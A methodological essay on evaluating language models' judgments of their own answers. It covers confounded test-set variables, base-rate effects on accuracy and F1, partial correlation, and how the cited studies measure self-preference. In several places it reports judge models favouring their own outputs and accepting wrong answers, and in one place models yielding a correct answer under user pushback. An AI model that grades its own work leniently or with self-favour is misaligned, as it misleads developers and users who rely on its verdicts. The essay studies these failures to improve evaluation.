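# Confounding and small-sample bias in evaluations of language-model self-judgment

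## What is being measured and how variables become confounded

Self-judgment is any verdict a language model gives on its own output or knowledge, such as whether its answer is right, whether that answer is better than another, or how sure the model is. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece by predicting what comes next, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. These programs tend to answer just as fluently when they lack the relevant knowledge as when they have it. Reliable self-judgment would help users know when to check an answer and let developers grade far more output than human graders can read.

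Researchers measure self-judgment by giving a model a set of questions, collecting its verdicts on the answers and comparing those verdicts with the facts. The model that gives the verdict is called the judge, whether the answer is its own or another model's. Typical findings are that a judge does better in mathematics than in law, or that it favours its own writing. Two problems recur in such findings. In many test sets, several properties of the items change together, so a difference that looks like an effect of subject matter may come from the question format or from how often the model answered correctly. And when researchers split the results by subject, the groups can become so small that the rates vary widely by chance.

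### The forms of self-judgment

The most direct method is to show a model its own answer and ask whether that answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version of this method, using models from Anthropic. The model first answered a question freely. A second prompt repeated the question with that answer and offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to (A), which they called P(True). When their largest model was first shown worked examples, the answers it rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Without examples, its ratings were mostly close to 50%.

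Some current work asks the judge for a verdict instead of a probability. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what models know back to their training data, gives the judge the question, the candidate answer and any reasoning the model wrote. The judge replies "correct" or "incorrect". Each verdict then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the judge called it correct.

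Other studies ask the model for a degree of confidence, and what that measures depends on when they ask. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) asks before the model has answered, so that the number reflects whether the model knows the answer rather than whether it can check one it has already given. *AwarenessBench* (2026) asks after the model has answered one of 453 questions from two existing test sets, and the score for the reported confidence does not depend on whether the answer was right. Stated confidence is a crude measure in either case. Earlier studies surveyed in *Don't Ask* (2026) found that the stated values cluster in a narrow high range and agree only weakly to moderately with the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words.

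A model can also predict its own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models could learn to do this for simple hypothetical situations, but did no better than baselines when the situation called for a long response such as a film review. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model set-ups, asking each model how often it would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with measured behaviour at 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test items raised this to 0.24. As a control, the models were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", with the same items on view, and the correlation was 0.28. The models' predictions seem to reflect a general theory of AI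 assistants that is slightly accurate for each model.

Finally, a judge can compare its own answer with other models' answers by picking between two, scoring each separately or ranking a whole panel. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This definition doesn't account for quality, and a model that writes the best answers should favour them. A stricter definition counts only favour beyond what the answer's quality warrants. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, approximates this by comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer with the rest of the panel's ranking of the same answer. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. Claude Opus 5's answers came first in 69.3% of judgments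 in that study, so just counting how often the model voted for itself would have confounded its bias with the quality of its answers.

### Task type, output label, correctness and domain

Four properties of an item can each move the verdict, whichever form the self-judgment takes.

Task type is what the model has to do and in what format, such as multiple choice, short answer or code. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares a format in which the model picks a letter with one in which the researchers score the text of each option as a continuation of the question. Scores differed significantly between the formats, and the size of the difference varied by task. Format requirements can also cause a model to fail a question it knows the answer to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks (the field's standard question sets), found that 21.1% of them require specific output formats.

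The output label is the word or letter in which the judge gives its verdict, such as "correct", "no" or "A". The prompts that Kadavath and colleagues print always pair "(A)" with "True", so a general leaning towards the letter A would raise P(True) however the model judged its answer. Judges do have such leanings. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reversed the order of two answers and found that MiniMax-M2.7, a strong judge, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, while the small Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0%. When letters are assigned by order, reversing the answers changes both the position and the letter of each, so the rate of changed verdicts alone doesn't show which one affected the judge.

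Correctness is whether the judged answer is right, as determined by an answer key, a software test or a grader. Errors in any of these carry over into the measure of correctness. Kadavath and colleagues marked trivia answers by comparing strings of text, which can count a right answer as wrong if its wording is unexpected. A judge that calls such an answer correct is then scored as wrong.

Domain is the subject matter, such as history or medicine. Of the four variables, readers care about domain most, and it is probably the one most often confounded with something else.

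### How a test set ties the variables together

The easiest way to build a broad test set is to pool existing benchmarks, but each usually has one format, one subject and one level of difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues' summary result pools five with equal weight: trivia questions, missing words in passages, arithmetic, worded mathematics problems and Python programming. They found that showing a model several of its own attempts before asking for a verdict helped a good deal on the first three and less on the last two, which they described as a divide between short and long answers. That may well be right, but the two groups of tasks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

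Comparisons between languages can be confounded in the same way. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), models answered 62% of the English items correctly and 48% of the items in Indian languages. The two sets of items came from different benchmarks, which may differ in origin, subject mix, difficulty, answer options and translation. The paper therefore reports the gap as a difference between two benchmark settings and does not attribute it to language. It says that a claim about language would require the same items in matched translation.

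Writing new items does not guarantee independence either. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for conflicts between AI agents that operate computers, includes an inventory of its 600 task specifications. The difficulty rating is 3 on every task, so it cannot explain any difference in results. The realism tags take five values but largely repeat two other fields. The list of permitted tools takes ten values, but these vary with the scenario, so a difference in results cannot be credited to the tools. The benchmark does not concern self-judgment, but a similar inventory would suit any test set that does, and would take an afternoon to compile.

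### The same judge in arithmetic and history

Correctness and domain can be confounded even when the items have no faults, because a model is better at some subjects than others. Suppose a judge calls 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong answers "correct", whatever the domain. It judges 100 arithmetic answers, 90 of them right, and 100 history answers, 50 of them right.

A judge's true positive rate is the share of correct answers that it calls correct, here 95%. Its true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it calls wrong, here 40%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two rates. The base rate is the share of judged answers that are correct. The counts below are averages, so some include halves.

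| | Arithmetic | History |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 90% | 50% |
| Correct answers called "correct" | 85.5 of 90 | 47.5 of 50 |
| Wrong answers called "wrong" | 4 of 10 | 20 of 50 |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 67.5% |

A report that gave only accuracy would say that the judge knows itself 22 points better in arithmetic. Yet its behaviour is identical in the two domains. With base rate $b$, accuracy is

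$$b \times 0.95 + (1-b) \times 0.40 = 0.40 + 0.55\,b$$

so every ten points of base rate add 5.5 points of accuracy. A judge that called everything "correct" would score 90% in arithmetic and beat this one, with a balanced accuracy of 50%.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for the balanced figure on these grounds (the F1 score, a common alternative, also moves with the base rate). They also show that when a judge's verdicts are used to compare two groups of answers, the measured difference equals the true difference times a multiplier. The multiplier is the true positive rate minus the share of wrong answers called correct, which for this judge is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The judge calls 91.5% of the arithmetic answers and 77.5% of the history answers correct, so it measures a gap of 14 points when the real gap is 40.

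Balanced accuracy removes only the effect of the base rate. If wrong answers were mostly obvious in history but mostly subtle in arithmetic, the true negative rate would differ between the two domains, and so would balanced accuracy.

### Confounding and aliasing

Two variables are confounded when they change together in the data, so that researchers can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, an epidemiology methods paper, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill and describes confounding as the mixing of the effect under study with extraneous effects.

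Epidemiologists also separate confounders from mediators. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* defines a confounder as a variable that is associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome but does not lie on the causal path between them. A mediator does lie on that path. Task type is usually a confounder, since history items are short-answer only because somebody built the set that way. Correctness looks more like a mediator, because the subject affects how often the model errs, and the judge gives different verdicts on wrong answers than on right ones. Whether to hold correctness fixed depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know if the judge behaves differently in history should compare right answers with right answers and wrong with wrong. If the question is how often a history student will receive a false verdict, the analysis should leave the base rate of errors in, and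 67.5% is the appropriate figure.

In the extreme case, two variables never vary separately, which statisticians call complete aliasing. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, shows how this arises in a three-factor experiment that saves money by running only half of the possible combinations. The design sets the third factor by multiplying the settings of the first two. The number the analyst computes for the third factor is therefore the sum of its own effect and the joint effect of the other two. The analyst can interpret that number as the third factor's own effect only by assuming that the joint effect is small.

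A self-judgment test confounds subject with format when every history item is short-answer and every arithmetic item is multiple choice. If history adds $d$ points to the judge's accuracy and the short-answer format adds $t$, the only contrast in the data, history accuracy minus arithmetic accuracy, equals $d + t$. A contrast of −20 fits $d = -20$ and $t = 0$, $d = 0$ and $t = -20$, or $d = +10$ and $t = -30$ equally well. Ten thousand more items of the same two kinds would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not separate $d$ from $t$, and neither would any regression on those data. Adding items of a kind the set lacks, such as multiple-choice history questions, would help.

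Yax and colleagues report and acknowledge a real instance of confounding. Their models' confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. But the untrained models stated their confidence as a number in words, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from a probe, a small added component that turns the model's internal activity into a score. The increase is therefore the joint effect of training and the change in read-out. Using an untrained probe for comparison would have told them little, because its output is arbitrary. Elsewhere in the study, they deliberately kept two variables apart by assigning whole topics to either the training or the test questions and choosing a split that kept the models' accuracy similar on both sets.

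### The standard error of a proportion

In principle, adding the missing combinations of variables solves aliasing. Each combination, such as wrong short answers in history, is a cell, and the number of cells grows quickly as variables are added. Three task types, two output labels, two states of correctness and ten domains make 120 cells, so a set of 1,200 items has an average of ten per cell.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that researchers might have asked. The standard error says how far a measured rate typically falls from the rate in that pool. For a rate $p$ on $n$ independent items it is

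$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side, though that rule becomes unreliable for very small groups.

In the arithmetic example, the true negative rate of 40% is based on ten wrong answers, so its standard error is 15.5 points and its confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 70%. In history, with fifty wrong answers, the standard error is 6.9 points. Correcting for the base rate with balanced accuracy raises the standard error in arithmetic from about 3.1 points for plain accuracy to about 7.8, because balanced accuracy gives half its weight to those ten answers. A researcher needs 96 wrong answers to reduce the standard error of the true negative rate to 5 points. That means judging about 960 answers in arithmetic, where the base rate is 90%, and 192 in history.

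## Judging correctness when most answers are correct

Developers often choose a judge model for how well it answers questions, assuming that a model that can solve a problem can also grade answers to it. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested that assumption with eleven judges and 21 subtasks of 100 questions each. Fourteen subtasks are subject areas of MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test. Three are school mathematics, including the word-problem set GSM8K, and in the other four the model picks which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Three weaker models answered every question, and each judge labeled each answer "correct" or "incorrect". The judges also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could compare a judge's verdicts on questions it could and couldn't answer.

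Lin and colleagues used F1 to score how well eleven models judged answers to MMLU Pro questions. Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.75 on the questions it had answered correctly itself and 32.74 on the ones it had got wrong. All eleven judges showed a gap in this direction, ranging from 31.52 to 56.01 points. But questions that are easy for one model tend to be easy for others, so the questions a judge can answer come with a higher share of correct answers to judge, and F1 rises with that share. This problem would arise with any judge, including the newer models that have since overtaken these eleven.

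### F1 and the base rate

F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of "correct" verdicts that the answers deserved. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Wrong answers that the judge rightly rejects appear nowhere in the formula. A judge that calls everything "correct" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $p$, so its F1 is

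$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A judge that accepts every answer has an F1 score of 0.95 at a base rate of 0.9, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.33 at 0.2. The judge from the arithmetic and history example catches 40% of wrong answers, yet it scores slightly lower in arithmetic, at 0.94, than a judge that accepts everything.

Llama 3.1 405B's F1 scores were 88.75 and 32.74. A judge that accepted every answer unread would get the same scores if about 80% of the answers were right in the first case and 20% in the second. Llama certainly did better than such a judge, but we can't tell that from the two F1 scores alone.

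The invented figures below separate the effect of the judge's knowledge from the effect of the mix of right and wrong answers.

| | Questions the judge can answer | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers called "correct" | 570 of 600 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Wrong answers called "incorrect" | 90 of 150 (60%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| F1 | 93% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 57.5% |

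Knowledge triples the share of wrong answers that the judge catches. If it made no difference and the judge caught 40% of wrong answers in both columns, balanced accuracy would be equal in the two columns, but F1 would still be 90% on the left and 67% on the right. About 24 of the 32 points of difference in F1 therefore come from the mix of correct and wrong answers.

### Splitting by whether the judged answer was right

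Lin and colleagues suspected something like this and split the judgments again by whether the judged answer was right. The judges did well on right answers and much worse on wrong ones, whether or not they could answer the question themselves. The researchers concluded that the mix of right and wrong answers affected the scores more than the judge's own ability did.

When every answer in a group is correct, a lax judge scores higher than a strict one. This explains why, in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite beat the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU Pro questions that the judge had answered incorrectly and the other model had answered correctly. Flash Lite said "correct" more often.

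Lin and colleagues' scores for groups in which every answer is wrong are ambiguous. Such a group can only score zero under their printed definition of F1, because the formula counts right answers that the judge accepted and there are none. Yet they report F1 scores of around 60% for Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 on wrong MMLU Pro answers to questions that these judges could answer. The caption to the same chart calls the scores accuracy, which would mean that the two judges caught about 60% of the wrong answers. If the researchers computed F1 with "incorrect" as the label to detect, precision would be 100% and a score of 60% would mean that the judges caught only 43%. On MT-Bench Writing, one of the sets about chatbot replies, the best judge scored 44%, which would mean a true negative rate of either 44% or 28%. Under both readings, judges accept a large share of wrong answers to questions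 they can answer themselves.

### How many answers judges wrongly accept

Lin and colleagues measured this leaning directly by subtracting the share of answers that were right from the share that the judge called "correct". The average excess ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 22 for Mistral Large 2. These averages weight three datasets by size, and MMLU Pro makes up seven eighths of the total. The excess was between 1 and 7 points on GSM8K, and between 23 and 36 on MT-Bench Writing.

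The excess equals the wrong answers accepted minus the right answers rejected, as a share of all answers, so it can't exceed the share that are wrong. The judge in the arithmetic and history example behaves identically in both subjects, but its excess is 1.5 points in arithmetic and 27.5 in history. The models got most GSM8K questions right, which leaves a judge few wrong answers to accept, so a small excess there isn't evidence that judges are more careful with mathematics.

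Because the excess is a difference, errors in opposite directions also cancel out, so a judge can have a small excess and still make many large errors. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five judges with human experts and finds four of them too generous on average. Grok 4.3 was the least generous of the four, scoring answers 2.01 points above the experts on average, but its typical deviation from them was 13.03 points, the largest of all five judges.

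### Partial correlation and its limits

Lin and colleagues then asked whether a judge's verdicts are more often right on questions it can answer, once the correctness of the judged answer is held fixed. They gave each judgment three variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. $G$ records whether the judge answered the question correctly, $J$ whether its verdict was right, and $A$ whether the judged answer was right. With $r$ for the ordinary correlation between two variables, the partial correlation of $G$ and $J$ given $A$ is

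$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{GA}\,r_{JA}$ is the correlation that $G$ and $J$ would have if they were related only through $A$. The formula subtracts this product and rescales the difference.

For eleven judges on three datasets, 25 of the 33 partial correlations fell below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. On MMLU Pro, by far the largest dataset, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to answer.

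That reading is too strong. In the invented table above, the plain correlation between answering and judging is 0.40 and the partial correlation is 0.23, similar to the MMLU Pro results. Yet the judge in that table catches three times as many wrong answers on questions it answers correctly itself as on questions it gets wrong. The coefficient is small because it pools right and wrong answers, and the judge's ability to answer a question makes no difference to how it judges right answers. Among the wrong answers alone, the correlation is 0.41.

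Binary variables also limit how high a correlation can go. Suppose a judge answers 90% of questions correctly and gives the right verdict 70% of the time. Even if every right verdict fell on a question it could answer, the plain correlation between the two would be only 0.51. Lin and colleagues call values above 0.5 strong, so this judge could barely pass their threshold. If a judge answers every question correctly, the correlation is undefined. Mistral Medium 3 did so on one of the mathematics sets, and the reported value of 0 for that set is a placeholder for zero divided by zero.

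Because $A$ has only two values, the linear adjustment completely removes its effect on the averages, which it may not do for a variable such as difficulty. But it adjusts for nothing else. Wrong answers may be harder to spot on hard questions than on easy ones, which could explain part of the remaining correlation. Reporting the true negative rate separately for questions the judge can and can't answer would be more informative than the coefficient.

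### Giving the judge its own answer as a reference

To align models' judging ability more closely with their answering ability, Lin and colleagues put the judge's own earlier answer into the prompt as the reference answer. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 now exceeded 0.5. The researchers conclude that, with this method, a model's score at answering reliably indicates how well it judges.

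Much of that rise follows from the design. A program with no ability to judge could output "correct" whenever the other model's answer matches the judge's own.

- If the judge's own answer is right, the program's verdict is always right.
- If the judge is wrong and the other model is right, the program's verdict is always wrong.
- If both are wrong, the verdict is wrong when they made the same mistake and right when they made different ones.

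So the program's verdicts are right exactly when the judge's own answers are right, except where the two models make different mistakes. On the questions in the invented table, the program's partial correlation would be between 0.73 and 1, depending on how often they make the same mistake.

The results fit this account. Mistakes coincide more often when there are few options to choose from. On MT-Bench Writing, where a model can only choose one reply, the other or a tie, the new correlations ran from 0.42 to 0.93, and nine of the eleven were above 0.69. On MMLU Pro, with up to ten options, they ran from 0.41 to 0.59. The judges didn't only compare answers with the reference, since the prompt also told them to solve the problem again. But a judge has little reason to reject a reference it wrote itself. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, 2026) identifies the judge's own knowledge as the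 source of some failures by judges that are given a reference, and here that knowledge and the reference usually agree.

The method can still help when the judge can answer the question itself. On wrong MMLU Pro answers to such questions, judges' scores rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. The standard prompt also told the judge to solve the problem first, but with the other model's answer in view, which may have swayed it. Judges got worse on questions they couldn't answer, because they now marked right answers against a wrong reference. Overall, the method beat the standard prompt on MMLU Pro only for judges that answered more than half the questions correctly.

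### Models judging their own answers

When a model judges its own answer, $G$ and $A$ are the same variable, because the judged answer is right exactly when the judge could answer the question. Partial correlation cannot separate them, so the analysis has to rely on the true positive and true negative rates.

Abhinav P M, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *The Riddle of Reflection*, report both. They gave five models 96 traditional riddles in each of seven Indian languages, under seven prompting methods. Each model then saw the riddle again with its own answer and judged whether the answer was correct, replying "Yes" or "No".

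| Model | Riddles solved | True negative rate | True positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.09% | 4.34% | 100% | 52.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.68% | 7.66% | 99.58% | 53.62% |
| Mistral-Saba | 18.21% | 43.57% | 86.28% | 64.93% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 15.09% | 10.40% | 96.60% | 53.50% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 9.95% | 42.09% | 95.73% | 68.91% |

When judging whether its own answers were correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro output "Yes" for about 97% of them, although most were wrong. A high base rate of correct answers can hide a judge's tendency to accept everything, but that tendency can evidently occur without one.

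Abhinav P M and colleagues conclude more broadly that models which solve more riddles are worse at recognising their own mistakes. Five models provide only weak evidence for this. Maverick solved fewer riddles than Mistral-Saba but still caught a far smaller share of its own errors. The rank correlation between riddles solved and the true negative rate is −0.7. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur nearly a quarter of the time with five models.

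The models also judged different sets of wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of the riddles, and its wrong answers to the rest may have been more plausible than the other models' wrong answers. The study scores each answer's similarity to the official solution. Assuming that answers matching the solution score 100, Gemini's wrong answers on Gujarati riddles without worked examples averaged about 82 and Scout's about 78. Some near misses may be acceptable solutions missing from the answer key.

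Such errors in the key are common where answers are short and free-form. In *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which covers questions whose answers are phrases in a given passage, exact match with the key correlated with human judgment at only 0.22, compared with 0.85 for a model used as judge. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, compares a judge with a rule-based check. The judge accepted answers that the rules rejected on 5.4% of items and rejected answers that the rules accepted on 1.0%. *MemLens* calls this leniency, but the models whose rankings fell most under the rules had written long justifications, so the rules may have been too strict. However, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer accept wrong answers too readily.

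Errors in the answer key can't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's low true negative rate, however. Even if half of its answers marked wrong were acceptable and it had accepted all of them, its true negative rate on the rest would be only 8.7%.

*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) removed a different confound, reliance on memory, by supplying all the necessary information in a passage. Two models answered questions from four reading-comprehension sets and then judged their own answers. They answered more accurately than they judged on every set except MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The models' internal attention to the passage was also three to five times lower when judging than when answering, and they barely used the answer they were judging.

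If judging is scored by plain accuracy, the comparison between answering and judging depends on the base rate of correct answers. When a model judges its own answers, this base rate is its answering accuracy, and a judge that accepts every answer would get the same score. The model therefore scores higher at answering than at judging whenever it rejects more right answers than wrong ones. The judge in the arithmetic and history example would score just below its answering accuracy in arithmetic and far above it in history. MuSiQue is probably the hardest of the four sets, so its lower base rate alone could make it the exception.

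Bandyopadhyay's training experiment is harder to explain this way. Further training on answering made the models accept too many answers, and training on judging made them worse at answering. In another field, *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) reports that many models are much better at judging whether a remark suits its context than at producing a suitable one. Whether judging is easier than answering seems to depend on the task, and any comparison also depends on how often a model could succeed at each by chance.

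### A leaning towards a word or a judgment about the answer

A model may output "Yes" for a wrong answer because it classifies the answer as correct, or because it is biased towards the word "Yes". Lin et al. and Abhinav P M et al. each used only questions where "correct" or "Yes" meant accepting the answer, so their data fit either explanation.

Asking about the same answers in the opposite direction would separate the two. Let $y_1$ be the share of wrong answers for which the judge says "Yes" to "Is this answer correct?", and $y_2$ the share for which it says "Yes" to "Is this answer wrong?". A judge with no leaning would have $y_1 + y_2 = 1$. If the leaning adds the same amount to both, then

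$$\text{leaning} = \frac{y_1 + y_2 - 1}{2}, \qquad \text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{y_1 + 1 - y_2}{2}$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on riddles, $y_1$ is about 0.96. If $y_2$ were 0.04, the model would really be treating 96% of its wrong answers as right. If $y_2$ were also 0.96, adjusted acceptance would be 50% and the verdicts would contain no information about the answers. The equal-addition assumption is doubtful near 0 and 1, and negation may itself confuse a model.

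It is therefore also worth varying the words and the order in which the prompt lists the options. Half the prompts could use "correct" and "incorrect", and the rest could use randomly assigned letters. Two directions, two sets of words and two orders make eight prompts. If the judge grades every answer under all eight, correctness, domain and difficulty are the same for each prompt, so any difference in acceptance must come from the prompt.

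Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the toxicity of the same 521 sentences on scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. With all ratings converted to the 1-to-7 range, changing only the scale moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. On the −3 to 3 scale, judges on average rated toxicity 0.31 points higher than human raters did, probably because zero on that scale suggests "neutral" rather than a midpoint. Longer prompts that explained what each value meant reduced the effect.

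In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rate answers known to be right or wrong, once with the correct answer shown and once without it. A judge that rates a wrong answer highly only when it can't see the correct one probably doesn't know the correct answer. If it still rates the wrong answer highly when shown the correct one, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation.

A model may also hold information that its verdict does not reflect. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that small models that write poor answers still carry strong signals of answer quality in their internal activity, and that a probe can read these signals. A low true negative rate measured from the word "Yes" is therefore weaker evidence about what the model could detect than about its verdict.

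### How far the prompt shifts leniency

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also measured how the prompt affects verdicts on correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 difficult questions, and the same ten models judged its answers after being shown the verified ones. Each judge used three prompts of increasing detail at two levels of reasoning effort, giving 12,000 verdicts per prompt. The researchers define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, while accuracy barely changed.

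The share of a judge's errors that are lenient can fall because the judge accepts fewer wrong answers or because it rejects more right ones. Multiplying the published error counts by the leniency rates shows which change occurred.

| Prompt | Errors | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| With some examples | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
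| With detailed rules and more examples | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The longest prompt prevented 81 wrong acceptances and caused 150 wrong rejections. For some judges, it prevented no wrong acceptances. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 22 wrong answers with both the shortest and the longest prompt, but its wrong rejections rose from 9 to 56. Its leniency therefore fell from 71.0% to 28.2%, although it caught no more mistakes. For gpt-oss 120b, wrong acceptances fell from 16 to 4, while wrong rejections rose from 9 to 25.

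The shift is small in absolute terms. The excess of "correct" verdicts was about 2 percentage points with the shortest prompt and 0.2 with the longest, far below the 11 to 22 points in the study by Lin and colleagues. Judges that can see the verified answer have much less room for error. Prompt design might matter more when a model judges its own answer without seeing the verified one, but this experiment can't show by how much.

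The experiment also cannot detect when nearly all the judges wrongly accept the same answer, because the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups agreed. This settled 553 of the 600 items. Comparisons between judges are more reliable, since all of them marked the same answers. Changing the reasoning effort shifted leniency by only 2.3 points, whereas switching models shifted it by up to 56.1. The most lenient judge was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was judging answers from another Gemini model, and 97.2% of its errors were wrong answers it accepted.

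## Self-preference and the quality of the answers

Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency towards another Gemini model in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment could reflect general leniency or a bias towards related models. To find out which, researchers must have a judge grade answers from several models, including its own. But a judge that rates its own answers highest may have written the best ones. Its scores alone can't separate quality from bias, so researchers need another source of information about quality, such as an answer key, human raters or other judges.

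### Tasks with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that have a right answer: 500 mathematics problems, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge (MMLU) and Python exercises with software tests. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie. If it picked a different winner in each order, the researchers counted a tie.

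The informative questions are those that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. Let $R$ be the number on which the judge's own answer is the right one and $W$ the number on which it is the wrong one. Let $r$ and $w$ be how many of each the judge decided in its own favour. Then

$$\text{deserved share} = \frac{r}{r+w}, \qquad \text{harmful rate} = \frac{w}{W}$$

and the researchers average both over the seven other models. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a deserved share of 96.57%. Its harmful rate was 86%, so when it was wrong and the other model was right, it nearly always still chose itself. Stronger models tended to have higher values of both. The researchers conclude that strong models prefer themselves mostly for good reason, but are more biased when they do err.

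The first conclusion needs a baseline, because a judge that always picked its own answer would have a deserved share of $R/(R+W)$, which depends only on how well it answers. If we treat the seven comparisons as one, Qwen's two published figures imply that $R$ is at least 24 times $W$, so a judge that always picked itself would have scored at least 96.0%. The figure of 96.57% therefore gives almost no information about Qwen's fairness. The same ratio implies that $W$ was at most about 20 of the 500 problems in a typical comparison, which is a small sample for estimating a rate of 86%.

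The weakest assumption is that a judge shows favouritism when it chooses its own wrong answer. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept the same mistake from any model, which can only be tested with matched wrong answers from other models. Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out long reasoning before the verdict, as would be expected if part of the problem were that the error was hard to find.

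### Subtracting an outside judgment

Most tasks that developers give to judges have no answer key. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used a "gold" panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They took 500 items each from a set of general instructions (AlpacaEval), a German–English translation set and a test of truthfulness. Two models answered each item, then the two models and the panel each chose the better answer.

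The method assumes that model A picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$. Here $\delta$ is the difference in quality between the two answers, $b$ is A's bias, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased judge would pick A's answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. Averaging over items gives A's win rate according to itself, $w_A$, and according to the panel, $w^*$. The bias measure is the difference between them:

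$$\text{DBG} = w_A - w^*$$

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's on 52.3% of the AlpacaEval items, while Llama picked Qwen's on 50.0%. The panel picked Qwen's answers on 54.5% of items, so Qwen's DBG is −2.2 and Llama's is +4.5. Without the panel's figure, the results could suggest that Qwen favours itself by 2.3 points.

These two scores add up to 2.3, the original disagreement, and that is no coincidence. If $w_B$ is the second model's win rate according to itself, the sum of the two DBG scores is

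$$(w_A - w^*) + \bigl(w_B - (1 - w^*)\bigr) = w_A + w_B - 1$$

The panel's judgment cancels out when the two models' scores are added. It affects only how the fixed total is divided between them, and a different panel may divide it differently. With all three gold judges, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.4 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.6. The researchers dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for a later experiment, and the scores for what appears to be the same pair became 3.3 and 18.7. The total was 22.0 both times, but the larger model's measured bias grew eightfold although none of its own verdicts had changed.

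To check the panel, the researchers had people compare 100 pairs of answers. The people and the panel gave the stronger model similar win rates, 63% and 66%, but they agreed on only 74% of the pairs. With those win rates, they would agree on 54% by chance.

A more serious problem is that DBG counts a judge's incompetence as bias. Suppose the panel gives a weak model 8% of the wins. If that model picks winners at random, it gives itself about 50%, so its DBG is 50 − 8 = 42 without any self-preference. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, paired with a Llama model 140 times its size, scored 41.7, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues interpret such results as evidence that larger models are less biased, and recommend them as judges. That may still be good advice, but the small models' scores could come largely from random verdicts on very unequal pairs.

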